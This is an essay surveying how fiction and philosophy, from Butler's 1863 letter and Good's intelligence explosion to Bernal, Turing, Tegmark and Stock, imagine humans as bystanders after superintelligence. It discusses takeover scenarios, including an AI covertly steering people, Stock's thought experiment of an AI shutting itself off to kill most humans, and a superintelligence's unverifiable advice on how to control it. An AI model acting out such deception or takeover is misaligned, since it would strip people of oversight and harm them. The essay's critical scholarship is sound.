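# Humans as bystanders: how fiction and philosophy have imagined life after artificial superintelligence

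## Stories in which humans survive but no longer matter

In *Towards a Poetics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2015), an essay on describing a superhuman mind without giving it human features, Nora Khan imagines a future in which people are "irrelevant bystanders". She writes that "we kneel at the outer wall of a kingdom we're locked out of". The people in this image have survived, but they have no part in what happens inside the kingdom.

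A bystander story is a story, essay or scenario in which humans survive, at least for a time, but no longer affect what matters most. The successor in such a story is whatever takes over humanity's leading place, whether machines, altered humans or a mixture. Novelists, scientists and philosophers have described futures like this for more than 160 years. The idea that people are building their own successors dates to the 1860s, within a decade of Darwin's *Origin of Species*, according to *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018). Taylor and Dorin find that some early writers welcomed the prospect as a way for humanity's reach to outlast the species.

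### Superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

In recent versions the successor is usually artificial superintelligence (ASI), a machine intellect that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. This definition follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), which counts scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields. Bostrom left open what a superintelligence would run on and whether it would be conscious. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things that no single person can, they are not intellects and do worse than one brain at many tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation.

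*From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, uses a stricter definition of ASI, requiring it to be more intelligent and capable than large organisations of humans. A machine that outthinks every individual scientist might still lose to ten thousand scientists working together, in which case those scientists would still decide some things. If it outthinks the ten thousand as well, people can't avoid becoming bystanders by working together.

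It is not obvious that a machine which overtook the best people would go on to leave them far behind. The standard argument that it would comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on German codes during the Second World War. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, needed only a few sentences for it. Spelled out, the steps are these:

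1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and so on. Good called the runaway an "intelligence explosion" and thought that it would leave human intelligence far behind.
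5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had argued from cost toward the same conclusion. If engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and one with that of the baby Newton for a small percentage more. They could then teach the machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. In the 1965 paper, Good also answered the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden, who saw no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man when it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be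 a bad bargain, but replied that double the cost might well buy ultraintelligence.

Almost by definition, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one. That doesn't guarantee runaway growth, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last. In a simple model, intelligence I grows at the rate dI/dt = c·I^k, where c is a positive constant. If k equals 1, growth is exponential, meaning intelligence grows by the same percentage every year. If k is less than 1, intelligence keeps growing but the yearly percentage shrinks. If k is greater than 1, growth is hyperbolic, meaning the yearly percentage keeps rising and, on paper, intelligence becomes infinite at a finite date.

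Genewein and colleagues think that recursive improvement, as Good's loop is now called, could in principle produce hyperbolic growth. But they call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption, because frictions in finite systems usually bend the curve into an S long before it reaches infinity. They judge that AI has only just begun to automate AI research, and nobody knows where the frictions would set in. An S-shaped curve may still level off far above the human level, which is enough for a bystander story.

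The filmmaker James Barrat complains in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote Good's passage nearly always drop his condition that the machine be docile. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, for example, ends the sentence at the word "make". The condition makes Good's promise look rather precarious, because the machine itself would have to tell people how to control it. They would depend on its cooperation before they had any means of securing it, and they would have no obvious way to check its advice. Vernor Vinge, who used "singularity" to mean the point past which humans cannot foresee the future, objected in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that such a machine would be no more humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

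Good's 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. But in a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat obtained from Good's former assistant, Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction". He thought that international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and that people were behaving like lemmings.

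Humans left far behind by machines might go extinct, but Turing described another possibility in 1951. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes his remark that even if people kept thinking machines subservient, for instance by cutting the power at strategic moments, they should as a species feel "greatly humbled". On this view, people could lose something important even if the machines did them no harm.

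### Extermination, enslavement and service

In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which brought the word "robot" into English, factory-made workers come to despise their human masters and kill all but one of them. In the film *The Matrix* (1999), machines use human bodies as a power supply and keep the minds in a simulated world. In *WALL-E* (2008), machines do everything for the passengers of a spaceship. *Gnirut* (2018), an essay on what automation will leave for humans to do, describes these passengers as "fat and lazy, although potentially happy".

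In stories of extermination, enslavement or service, people still matter to the machines, if only as an enemy or a fuel. Čapek's robots hate people, the machines of *The Matrix* need them, and the machines of *WALL-E* look after them. In the bystander story, people don't matter to the machines, as at the wall of Khan's kingdom.

The survey *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, which covers 300 works, similarly separates the fear of an uprising from the fear of obsolescence. It pairs obsolescence with the hope for "ease", a life free of work. The pairing is apt, because many bystander stories describe a future that some readers would see as freedom from work and others as no longer being needed. But the survey uses obsolescence mainly to mean redundancy, and people can lose their place in other ways too.

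The boundaries between these stories and the three related kinds are loose. Bystanders survive only as long as their successor tolerates them, and a successor that ignores them may destroy them as a side effect of its actions. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) reports that in nearly all serious accounts of the singularity, the risk comes not from a robot uprising but from indifference to humans, modeled on humans' own indifference to less intelligent species. The definition includes the words "at least for a time" because such a story can begin with humans as bystanders and end with their extinction.

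Machines that serve people can gradually come to exclude them. Taylor and Dorin summarise John W. Campbell's story "The Machine" (1935), in which a human-like race on a distant planet lets a thinking machine meet all its basic needs. The people lose their intelligence, their civility and the ability to look after themselves, and begin to treat the machine as a god. It finally leaves the planet so that they can learn to live independently again. Vinge found a gentler version in Isaac Asimov's robots, whose makers build rules of obedience into them. He imagines a willing slave with a thousand times its owner's abilities, which could grant the owner's every safe wish and still have 99.9% of its time free. That time would go into what Vinge calls "a new universe we never really understood".

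*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises twelve futures from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. In "Zookeeper", an all-powerful AI keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. They are prisoners, but they seem to do nothing for their keeper, which makes them closer to bystanders than to slaves. In "Descendants", the species ends, as in *R.U.R.*, but hardly anyone minds. The AIs that replace humanity allow it a graceful exit, and the last people feel the pride of parents whose child has surpassed them.

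### Four kinds of exclusion

People can be locked out in at least four ways. They lose power when others make the decisions. In Tegmark's "Benevolent Dictator" future, everybody knows that the AI runs society, and most people approve. They lose understanding when they cannot follow what is happening, as Good conceded when he declined to guess what principles machines would devise for designing later machines. They lose useful work when nobody needs what they can do. In Good's 1962 essay, the machines tackle the hardest problems and human scientists "might have to take a back seat". Finally, the successor may pay them no particular attention, so that humanity becomes, in Khan's phrase, "merely one entry of many".

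One kind of exclusion can occur without the others. The passengers in *WALL-E* have no work, but the ship attends to them all day. In Tegmark's "Protector God" future, as Conn describes it, an AI intervenes so discreetly that people feel in charge of their own destiny and many doubt that it exists. They have lost much or all of their power without finding out. Ants at the bottom of a garden are in nearly the opposite position, because the gardener ignores them and they run the nest as they always have. People whom a superintelligence ignores may therefore govern themselves more than people it cares for well, at least until it does something that disrupts their lives.

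The four are still somewhat connected. People who cannot follow a decision cannot sensibly overrule it, so losing understanding tends to lead to losing power. Losing power leads less reliably to losing understanding, since a dictator's subjects may understand him well.

### Forecasts, thought experiments and satires

Writers about superintelligence make forecasts, pose thought experiments and write satire, sometimes in the same sentence, and each form has a different test. A forecast claims that something will happen, and events can show it to be wrong. A thought experiment supposes that something has happened and works out what would follow, so it is sound if its conclusions follow from what it supposes. A satire exaggerates to criticise something that already exists, and it succeeds if readers recognise the target.

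In his 1962 essay, Good writes that machines could make useful political and economic suggestions. If the advice was sound and arrived in "impressive status-acquiring boxes", he argues, the world would finally get a *deus ex machina* that worked, like the god whom ancient dramatists lowered onto the stage to sort out the plot. The passage can be read as a forecast that computers will one day advise governments, and as a thought experiment about what, besides being good, advice needs before people will act on it. It is also a joke at the expense of officials who judge advice by the grandeur of its source.

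What counts as an objection to a passage depends on whether it is read as a forecast, a thought experiment or a satire. In 1962 Good guessed that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive in 1978, and in 1965 he called it "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. Both dates passed without one. That counts against Good as a forecaster, but it does not affect the five steps of his argument. Tegmark told IEEE Spectrum that he really does not like it when people ask what will happen, and he invited the public to vote on which of his twelve futures they would prefer. Pointing out that most of those futures will not occur therefore does not refute his list. But this flexibility also lets an author whose prediction fails say afterwards that it was only a thought experiment, and a reader who takes a satire literally may spend a good deal of effort refuting a claim that nobody made.

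### Eight works and five questions

The eight works below range from Samuel Butler's newspaper letter of 1863 to a research paper of 2025. They were chosen because they show people being excluded in different ways, rather than for their fame. The discussion of each work covers who surpasses humanity, what people keep, what they lose, who tells the story, and what the author meant to show, which may be a danger, a consolation or a fault in the society of the day. The narrator matters because several works are written as a lecture, editorial or letter by an invented speaker, who may not share the author's opinions.

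The successors in these works are not always machines. J. D. Bernal in 1929 and Ted Chiang in 2000 imagined altered humans who leave ordinary people behind.

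## Samuel Butler, 1863: humans as the machines' domestic animals

The earliest of the eight works is Samuel Butler's *Darwin among the Machines*, a short letter that the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* printed on 13 June 1863 under the pen name Cellarius. Butler, later known as a novelist, was twenty-seven and farming sheep in the back country of New Zealand. He had read Darwin's *Origin of Species* a year or two after it came out and admired it. In the letter, he argues that machines will succeed humans as rulers of the earth and that people will be better off for it, but then calls on people to destroy every machine.

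### A new kingdom of life

Butler begins by comparing the lever, which he takes to be the ancestor of all machines, with the engines of the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the time. He writes that plants and animals have hardly advanced by comparison. He proposes treating machines as a new kingdom of life. In his account, plants developed out of minerals, animals came after plants, and in the last few ages a "mechanical kingdom" has appeared, of which people have so far seen only the prehistoric forms.

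In Darwin's theory of natural selection, animals vary, and the variants that suit their surroundings leave more offspring. Machines do not compete for food or mates, so Butler argues that human use shapes them instead. People keep and copy the machines that serve them well and abandon the rest. He also sees traces of descent in the watch, which developed from the cumbrous clocks of the thirteenth century, much as small modern vertebrates developed from huge ancestors. He thinks clocks may one day die out as the great reptiles did. Some machines even have rudimentary organs, useless parts left over from an ancestor that needed them. His later example was the little knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe, which had once kept the hot bowl off the table.

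People are therefore making their own successors and giving them more "self-regulating, self-acting power" every day. In 1863 that meant devices like the governor of a steam engine, which lets in less steam as the engine speeds up. Butler predicts that this power will do for machines what intellect has done for humans. He does not claim that machines will think, so a reader can accept the prediction without deciding whether a machine could be conscious.

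Butler predicts that, over the ages, humans will find themselves inferior to machines in both power and self-control. The machines will be free of greed, jealousy and guilt. They will also escape some of the miseries that make Hamlet think of suicide, which Butler borrows from the "To be, or not to be" speech. Slaves will feed them and physicians will repair them. The machines will not die in the ordinary way, because no machine wears out in every part at once.

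Butler predicts that humans will then be to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". He argues that because people treat their animals kindly on the whole, the machines will treat people kindly too, and humans will probably live better in domestication than in their present wild state.

A page later, Butler calls for war on the machines. He writes that more men become slaves to them every day, and that it is only a question of time before the machines rule. He wants people to destroy every machine and return to the primeval condition of the race. If anyone replies that this is impossible, he argues, the reply proves that "the mischief is already done" and that people have accepted their bondage. He then offers the subject as a gift to the members of the Philosophical Society.

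### Why the machines would be kind

Butler argues that machines will treat people kindly because they will depend on them, just as people look after animals because they depend on them. Machines will need people to feed, mend, breed and bury them. He supposes that every animal in Britain except man died and that all trade with other countries stopped. The loss of human life would be fearful, he writes, and the machines would be as badly off or worse if mankind died out.

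But machines that needed humans would not necessarily treat them kindly. Farmers need sheep and still kill them. An owner who needs a herd has a reason to keep the herd going, but not to keep an animal that costs more than it yields, and a worn-out horse in 1863 was likely to be slaughtered. Butler points out that machines cannot eat people. They could still overwork them, decide which of them should breed, or let the old ones starve. At best, his argument is a reason to expect machines to preserve the human species, and a much weaker reason to expect them to protect any particular human.

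Butler admits that the machines' need for people may also end. They depend wholly on people only until their own "reproductive organs" have developed. He accepts that this could happen, because "man's interest lies in that direction" and machinery already helps to make machinery. He then jokes about the courtship of steam engines, but the difficulty is real. If people favour machines that save labour, they will sooner or later favour machines that save the labour of building and repairing machines. The process that makes the machines powerful would then also remove their reason to be kind, even if nobody intended it.

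Butler does not say what would happen to people if machines stopped needing them, but the fate of other animals suggests some possibilities. When lorries and tractors replaced working horses, owners bore the horses no ill will but stopped breeding them, and within a couple of generations most of the horses in countries such as Britain and the United States were gone. Dogs did better, because people like having them about. Farmers neither need nor especially like sparrows, but the birds carry on as long as they don't get in the way.

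Humans would be bystanders in the full sense only once the machines no longer needed them. Until then, people matter to the machines as a herd matters to a farmer. They have lost power, but they have plenty of work, and their masters take a close interest in their health. In J. D. Bernal's 1929 version, superior beings might keep the earth as a human zoo without needing the people in it.

Butler's analogy also leaves out an advantage people have over sheep. Sheep don't know that anyone depends on them and can't agree to stop growing wool, but people could refuse to stoke the engines. His call to arms is therefore less silly than it sounds, because people would need to refuse while the machines still depend on them for stoking.

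Butler's last argument, that anyone who calls the war impossible has admitted defeat, is clever but unsound. People cannot give up wheat either, but it does not rule them. Butler himself says that the machines cannot do without people, so by the same test the machines would be the slaves. Servitude requires a master whose wishes prevail over one's own, and the steam engines of 1863 had no wishes. The argument does support a smaller but still rather unsettling conclusion, that people can lose the power to turn back even though nobody has taken it from them.

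### The happiness of sheep

Butler was a sheep farmer, writing for a paper whose readers included other sheep farmers. In the passage on kindness, he remarks that "there can be no doubt" that human meat-eating has made the lower animals far happier than they would otherwise have been.

Butler could have made a serious argument for this claim. Most farm animals would never have lived if nobody ate them, and a short, decent life may be better than none. Instead, he says there is no doubt, where doubt is most natural, and considers only the eaters' point of view. A reader who has agreed so far must then imagine a machine giving the same assurance about humans. In the next sentence Butler adds that the machines "cannot kill us and eat us as we do sheep", which is an odd reassurance to offer if sheep have benefited as much as he claims.

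Butler seems to be mocking masters who vouch for the happiness of those they use. If so, he is imitating how masters talk when he promises that people will be better off under the machines, and he may not have believed it himself. His later use of the same passage supports this reading.

### The Book of the Machines

Butler enlarged the letter for a London paper, *The Reasoner*, in 1865, and rewrote it again for *Erewhon* (1872), the novel that made his name. In the novel, a traveller reaches an undiscovered country whose name is an anagram of "nowhere" and whose people allow no complicated machines. A scholar there gives him the treatise that led to this ban some five hundred years earlier. The treatise had started a civil war between machinists and anti-machinists that was said to have killed half the population. The traveller translates the treatise but skips the parts he cannot follow,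 so any opinion in these chapters reaches the reader through an invented Erewhonian and an unreliable translator.

The Erewhonian begins by arguing that nobody can be sure machines will never become conscious. An observer of the young earth, when it was a hot ball with a cooling crust, would have sworn that it could never produce a mind, and he would have been wrong. The Erewhonian says he fears the speed at which machines are changing, not any existing machine, and he thinks it safer to stop them early.

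He then takes up the objection that machines cannot reproduce. Red clover needs the humble bee (an old name for the bumblebee) to reproduce, he answers, yet everyone agrees that clover has a reproductive system, and the bee is part of it. People may likewise be part of the machines' reproductive system. He also argues that a steam engine need not be produced by another steam engine, because a complicated machine is like a city, and specialised machines breed each of its parts. Taylor and Dorin see this as an early account of machines that reproduce collectively, and find the idea again in Čapek's robot factory. The argument is ingenious as biology, but it does little for the case against the machines. Clover would die out without bees, and machines that need people to reproduce are still as dependent on them as they were in 1863.

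The treatise is much better on competition. To the objection that machines will always be servants, the writer replies that "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master". Machines cannot struggle for existence themselves, so people do it for them. A man who fails to encourage good machines and scrap bad ones falls behind his rivals and may be ruined. By looking after their own interests, people together advance the machines whether or not anyone wants that result. Steam power has also allowed the population to grow, so suddenly giving up steam would bring anarchy. The writer reckons that if all machines and all knowledge of them vanished at once, humanity would be extinct in six weeks.

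This argument does not require machines to have minds, wishes or offspring. It also explains how machines that people select for their usefulness could end up in charge, which the letter had left unclear. Humans normally breed animals that suit them, such as sheepdogs and sheep. Competition disrupts this pattern with machines, because the machine that suits each manufacturer may not suit manufacturers as a whole.

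Near its end, the treatise repeats the 1863 consolation, in places almost word for word, including the horse and the dog, the beneficent rule, and the happiness of animals that people eat. But the writer now attributes it to other people, who would accept "so dishonourable a future". They add that most people will agree to any arrangement that gives them better food and clothing for less money, and that the change will be too gradual to offend anyone's pride. The writer answers that he has nothing in common with them. He refuses to believe that machines could supersede his race, just as he refuses to believe that his remotest ancestors were anything but human. If even one of them had been another kind of being, he would lose all self-respect.

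Readers of 1872 who accepted Darwin already believed they had nonhuman ancestors, and had presumably kept their self-respect. Butler has complacent-sounding people offer the consolation and a vain-sounding man rebut it. The vain man persuades the Erewhonians, who destroy their machines.

### Machines as limbs

Butler had attacked the takeover theory in print long before the novel. On 29 July 1865, four weeks after *The Reasoner* ran the enlarged version in London, *The Press* published his "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly "drunken night-thoughts"), later reprinted in *Canterbury Pieces*. In it he calls it a mistake to "animalise" machines, as a previous correspondent of the paper, Butler himself, had done.

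On this second view, machines are limbs that people make and carry outside their bodies. The first was a stick that a wise ape picked up. An umbrella is a limb that people add when it rains, a pocket-book holds their memory, and a railway train is a "seven-leagued foot" that five hundred people can own at once. Machines are therefore not a rival race that could succeed humans. Each invention makes people more capable and also changes their children, who grow up in a world the invention has altered.

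In Butler's view, machines are extra limbs, and some people can afford more of them than others. A rich man in New Zealand, unlike a poor one, can go to England whenever he likes, as if the steamship were part of him. Butler concludes that rich and poor differ more in their physical organisation than the so-called races do, and that the Rothschilds are the most astonishing organisms the world has yet seen. He describes people's respect for the rich as the "affectionate reverence which a dog feels for man".

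In 1863 Butler imagines machines domesticating humanity. He returns to the dog comparison in 1865, but now the masters are people with many machines and the dogs are people with few. He partly withdraws the idea in his next paragraph, and it is certainly a joke about snobbery. It is also arguably the more plausible of the two forecasts, since it requires only that some people get much more out of machines than others do.

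In *Erewhon*, a second native writer argues that machines are extra human limbs, but he loses the debate. He also worries, in a reversal of the joke about the Rothschilds, that machines might "so equalise men's powers" that the weak would survive as easily as the strong, until the human body became a useless leftover like the knob on the pipe. E. M. Forster, who acknowledged Butler's influence, gave the underground people of "The Machine Stops" (1909) roughly this kind of body.

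### Mockery or warning

Several reviewers of *Erewhon* thought that the machine chapters mocked Darwin by reducing his theory to an absurdity, which mortified Butler. In a letter to Darwin (*From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, Darwin Correspondence Project), he wrote that his own theory about machines was "obviously absurd" and that he had first worked it out "for mere fun". He had put it in the novel to show how easily a little ingenuity can make an absurd proposition plausible. His target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), in which Bishop Joseph Butler had defended Christianity by comparing it with the course of nature. He said he had kept this quiet partly because the novel already contained as much heresy as it could bear, and partly because a puzzle amuses readers more than an explanation does.

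In the preface to the second edition, Butler made the same defence in public. He wrote that few things would be more distasteful to him than to laugh at Mr Darwin. He called the chapters an example of "the specious misuse of analogy" and was surprised that no reviewer had guessed which book they were aimed at, but he still declined to name it.

Butler gave a different account eight years later in *Unconscious Memory* (1880), after he had turned against Darwin. He recalled seriously asking whether a living thing is only a very complicated machine. If it is, he could see no reason why a machine that became complicated enough should not count as alive. That line of thought led to the 1863 letter. He soon dropped that idea for the view that machines are limbs, which he believed more and still held while he was writing *Erewhon*. He said he gave the takeover far more space in the novel because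 "there was more amusement in the other view".

Butler had something at stake in both accounts. In 1872 he was writing to a man he admired and feared he had insulted, and in 1880 he wanted to show that he had developed his own theory of heredity honestly, step by step, over many years. But both accounts imply that he did not expect machines to take over, so it is hard to read the chapters as an earnest warning. He is also unlikely to have been mocking Darwin, whom he still admired at the time. Mockery of bad analogies fits the novel best, although mocking the bishop does not explain the 1863 letter, which Butler said began as fun.

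Whether Butler believed his argument does not settle whether it is good. His analogies, such as watches as little animals and steam engines in love, mostly show that words for living things can be stretched to cover machines. Butler's own verdict seems fair for the analogies. The argument from competition hardly depends on them, and it is more convincing than a joke required.

### Turing's heresy and Stock's willing servants

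Alan Turing was fond of *Erewhon* in his late teens, according to his mother. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the BBC radio discussion programme *The '51 Society*, Turing (1951) assumed for the sake of argument that thinking machines were possible and asked what would follow. He thought intellectuals would resist for fear of losing their jobs, but would probably be wrong, because they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying. The machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. At some stage, therefore, people should expect them to take control in the way Butler's novel describes.

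The machines never take control in *Erewhon*. The Erewhonians destroy them first, and the takeover appears only as a prophecy in an old treatise. Turing repeated the prophecy without the satire around it, though he perhaps added some of his own, since his passage partly teases intellectuals. He also changed how the machines improve. Butler's machines need people to build better ones, but Turing's improve by talking to each other, which removes their dependence on people. Butler had based his hopes of kind treatment on that dependence, and Turing gave no other reason to expect it. He also did not suggest destroying the machines.

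The other half of Butler's picture, in which people serve machines while believing themselves the masters, became a joke in Laurence Manning's story "The Call of the Mech-Men" (1933). Taylor and Dorin describe how its alien robots laugh at humans for thinking they are the masters of machines that they feed, tend and improve every year. The biophysicist Gregory Stock makes almost the same joke about AI in his book *Generation AI and the Transformation of Human Being* (2026). An extract, *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, imagines a rather dim AI that wants human minions and decides to let them think that everything is their own idea. It would have them build power stations and chip factories, mine rare earths, carry phones that record what they say and hand over control of their weapons. Stock's joke is that people already do all this, and that many of the brightest neglect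 their families to do it. A superintelligence would have little reason to get rid of such servants, especially as they are cheap.

Butler had said much the same of the stokers and engineers of 1863, and the same objection applies to both. People build data centres for profit, for national advantage or out of curiosity. Their work also helps AI, but that does not make them its servants, any more than growing wheat makes a farmer the servant of wheat. To show servitude, Stock would need cases in which people's aims conflict with the AI's and the AI's prevail. In all his examples, the two coincide.

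Stock also shows how his own reassurance could fail. If the AI did tire of people, he writes, it would need only to wait a century while they taught robots to do every human job and came to rely on AI for food, heat, transport and company. Then it could switch itself off. Stock guesses that 95% of the population would die within months, after which the AI could restart and hunt down the survivors. He does not believe in such doomsday scenarios and offers this one as a challenge to readers who do. It resembles the Erewhonian's six weeks without machines, but the dependence in Butler's letter is mutual. By the end of Stock's century, people still need the machines, but robots can do everything that people once did for them.

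## J. D. Bernal, 1929: Earth as a zoo for unmodified humans

Butler's machines look after people because they need them. In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil*, J. D. Bernal (1929) imagined keepers who had once been people themselves and no longer needed the people they kept. Bernal, then twenty-seven, was an Irish crystallographer and a committed Marxist. In *Worldly Devils*, the historian Patrick McCray writes that London's *Daily Herald* covered the book under the headline "NO MORE SEX!" and described men with ears under their lungs.

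The World of the title is physical nature, the Flesh is the human body, and the Devil is people's own desires, fears and stupidities. Bernal considers these three enemies one at a time, supposing that people make progress against each while nothing else changes. In the last two chapters he combines the results and arrives at the idea of Earth as a zoo for unmodified humans.

### From patient to composite mind

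In what Bernal calls a fable, the first of humanity's successors is an eminent physiologist who breaks his neck and must give up either his body or his life. A supply of fresh blood can keep his brain alive, as experimenters had already shown with a dog. Surgeons then attach his nerves to artificial eyes, ears and limbs, because a brain cut off from the world would be as good as dead.

If the patient finds this existence tolerable, others may choose it as the normal second half of life. They would first spend sixty to a hundred and twenty years in a "larval" stage, dancing, writing poetry and making love. After surgery, each would be a brain floating in a short, rigid cylinder, with a mechanical heart and lungs and appendages like a crustacean's. Bernal thinks this body would be more efficient, because a civilised worker's limbs use nine-tenths of the energy in his food and do little for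 his mind.

Bernal reasons that if a nerve can drive an electrical device, it can also drive a cell in someone else's brain. Brains that stayed in contact would begin to work as one compound mind, sharing memories and feelings while keeping some individuality. New members would replace those who died, so the compound mind might live indefinitely. Some members would specialise in perception and others in maintenance, until the group became a hierarchy.

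Bernal's scenario includes no computers. In a 1968 foreword, he lists the electronic computer among the triumphs that came after the book. He did expect synthetic parts to eventually replace brain cells without interrupting consciousness, which would make an altered human hard to distinguish from a machine. But the successors he imagines all have a human past, which gives them a possible reason for kindness that Butler's machines lacked.

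### What humanity is for after plenty

Bernal reaches the split in humanity by asking what purpose the human race serves at present. He rejects the answer "for the glory of God" because it applies equally well to the rest of creation. Human societies, he argues, are cooperatives for producing food and comfort, whereas insect societies exist mainly to reproduce. He thinks the human task is nearly done, and that permanent plenty will come even if stupidity and vested interests delay it for centuries.

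Humanity could then settle down to what Bernal calls an eternity of methodical enjoyment, or it could find a new purpose, just as evolution has turned means into ends before. Primates developed intelligence to get what they wanted in a difficult world, and their descendants might come to live in order to think. But if people could control their feelings directly, Bernal expects that a great majority would settle for more or less ecstatic happiness, while "the man of the future" would have discovered that happiness is not the purpose of life.

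### Reasons for and against a split

His main argument that only some people would change is about fish. A few fish came out of the sea and became land animals, but Bernal points out that far more stayed where they were. Evolution seldom converts a whole way of life into another. It lets one promising branch expand, sometimes at the expense of the rest. (The fish that stayed did well for some hundreds of millions of years, until descendants of the ones that left came back with nets.)

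Bernal recognizes that the analogy is weak. Humanity is now practically a single society, and he knows of no precedent for a new type arising within one. Past aristocracies never became separate species because they differed from other people only superficially and did not keep advancing, so the rest caught up. He thinks an aristocracy of scientists would be different because joining a compound mind requires surgery, which is harder to copy than manners, and because the scientists would keep improving themselves.

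Bernal expects that scientists would not need to seize power, because scientific bodies would remain advisory while advice gradually became more powerful than force. Psychology and physiology would let the rulers keep the masses harmlessly occupied, in "a perfect docility under the appearance of perfect freedom". He thinks this could last only if the rulers were scientists, because any other rulers would shut out clever people, who would eventually revolt. The scientists and those who thought like them might make up a tenth of the world's population. The rest, enjoying peace and plenty, would leave these "fanatical but useful people" alone and would notice too late that something terrifying had happened.

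Against all this, Bernal sets three considerations:

- Research needs money and more and more routine workers, which it must get from the rest of society.
- It also needs first-class minds. Until somebody can identify a genius in the cradle, or manufacture one, science must recruit from the whole population.
- Scientists feel loyal to humanity. They would be more shocked than anyone to hear that they were founding a new species.

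Bernal thinks these obstacles will weaken. Scientific corporations might become almost independent states with their own funds, or, in a secure Soviet state, scientific institutions might gradually become the government. The first two obstacles are forms of dependence, and they weaken because each advance makes the outsiders less useful, just as Butler's machines stop needing stokers.

Even if scientists no longer needed other people, they could remain loyal to them. Bernal's only reply is that scientists do not control where science takes them, and that their curiosity may prove stronger than their humanity. He could have made a better reply from his previous chapter, where he predicts that people will alter their bodies before anyone knows how this will affect their minds. A scientist who promises to look after everyone else before having his body altered cannot know whether he will still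 want to keep the promise afterward.

Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, wrote in 2017 that humans would be the first species to design its own descendants, and that our best hope of surviving superintelligence was to merge with it. The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* replies that the very rich would never let the masses join them. Bernal worried less about people being excluded, because he thought most would find the idea repulsive, and he admits to having felt that distaste himself.

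### The zoo and the even chance

If the split happens, the two kinds of human must share a world or divide it. Bernal suggests, more darkly, that there may not be room for both. He writes calmly that the better organised beings would then be obliged "in self-defense" to reduce the numbers of the others until they were no longer a serious inconvenience. He adds that, from one point of view, "the humanity that counts" would have changed together and left behind only the stupid and the stubborn, though a reader may ask who decides which humans count.

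Bernal calls space a very convenient solution. The altered humans would live there, where a brain in a cylinder is better off than a body that needs air and food, and the old mankind would keep the earth. The successors might regard the old mankind with "a curious reverence". They might also turn the earth into a human zoo, managed so intelligently that its inhabitants would not know they were there only for observation and experiment.

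At the start of the chapter, Bernal gives his general scheme for the transformation of humanity as a whole, "or something like it", about an even chance, but he does not explain how he arrived at that figure. He gives no separate probability for the zoo, which he introduces with "might". In his 1968 foreword, he wrote that the book's final chapters needed the most alteration "and real predictive power".

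Bernal had doubts in 1929 as well. The zoo should please everybody, he writes, since the scientists get their knowledge and the humanists get the good life on earth. But "somehow it fails" because it is probable. "We do not really expect or want the probable," he says. Even the least religious, he says, hope that some superhuman event will bring the universe to perfection or destruction without their help. He ends by asking whether people who can foresee the results of their actions will turn away from a future that offends their earliest desires, or will change those desires to suit it.

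### A captivity nobody notices

Predictability seems an incomplete explanation of why the zoo disappoints, because people may also dislike the idea of keeping humans in a zoo. The idea was less fanciful then than it sounds now. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, the Tierpark Hagenbeck in Hamburg had an African village built inside its walls just before the First World War. Unlike the people on show there, Bernal's humans cannot see who is watching them, and they have health, plenty, the arts and the whole earth, so it is harder to say what they have to complain about.

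The experiments are the easiest part to object to. Observation alone takes little from people except privacy, but to learn how people behave in a famine, the keepers may have to start one. The inhabitants would notice the famine but not its cause, and might blame the weather or the government.

Even if the keepers are kind, the humans' contentment would not show it. Contentment is normally some evidence that a society treats people well, but in Bernal's world the authorities have used psychology to produce it, and they could have produced it just as easily in people they treated badly. The humans' own reports of happiness would sound more convincing than Butler's sheep farmer vouching for his sheep, but they would prove no more.

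Another way to judge the secrecy is to ask how people would feel if they found out. A man usually doesn't feel wronged when he learns that his friends have been planning a surprise party, but he usually does when he learns that his wife has been unfaithful for twenty happy years, and the happiness of those years makes it worse. Some inhabitants of the zoo would not mind, while others would feel that their elections and discoveries had been a performance. If the keepers hide the truth because they expect people to object, they know they do not have consent.

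An honest zoo would be much better. The keepers would explain the arrangement and let anyone apply for the operation. Most people might stay. They would still depend on the keepers, who could change their minds about the arrangement, and it would still be an open question whether a contented life without influence is a good one.

Scott Alexander defends something close to this in Astral Codex Ten's *Against Against Handover*. He rejects successionism, which he defines as AIs taking over and killing people or overriding their interests. But he thinks well-designed AIs in positions of control could plausibly serve human interests. He sees the state as a service provider, so if robot legislators served people better, he sees no more reason to keep human legislators than to keep human dustmen. In one of his examples, an AI runs for president against four human politicians, and voters may choose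 it because it is wiser and more honest.

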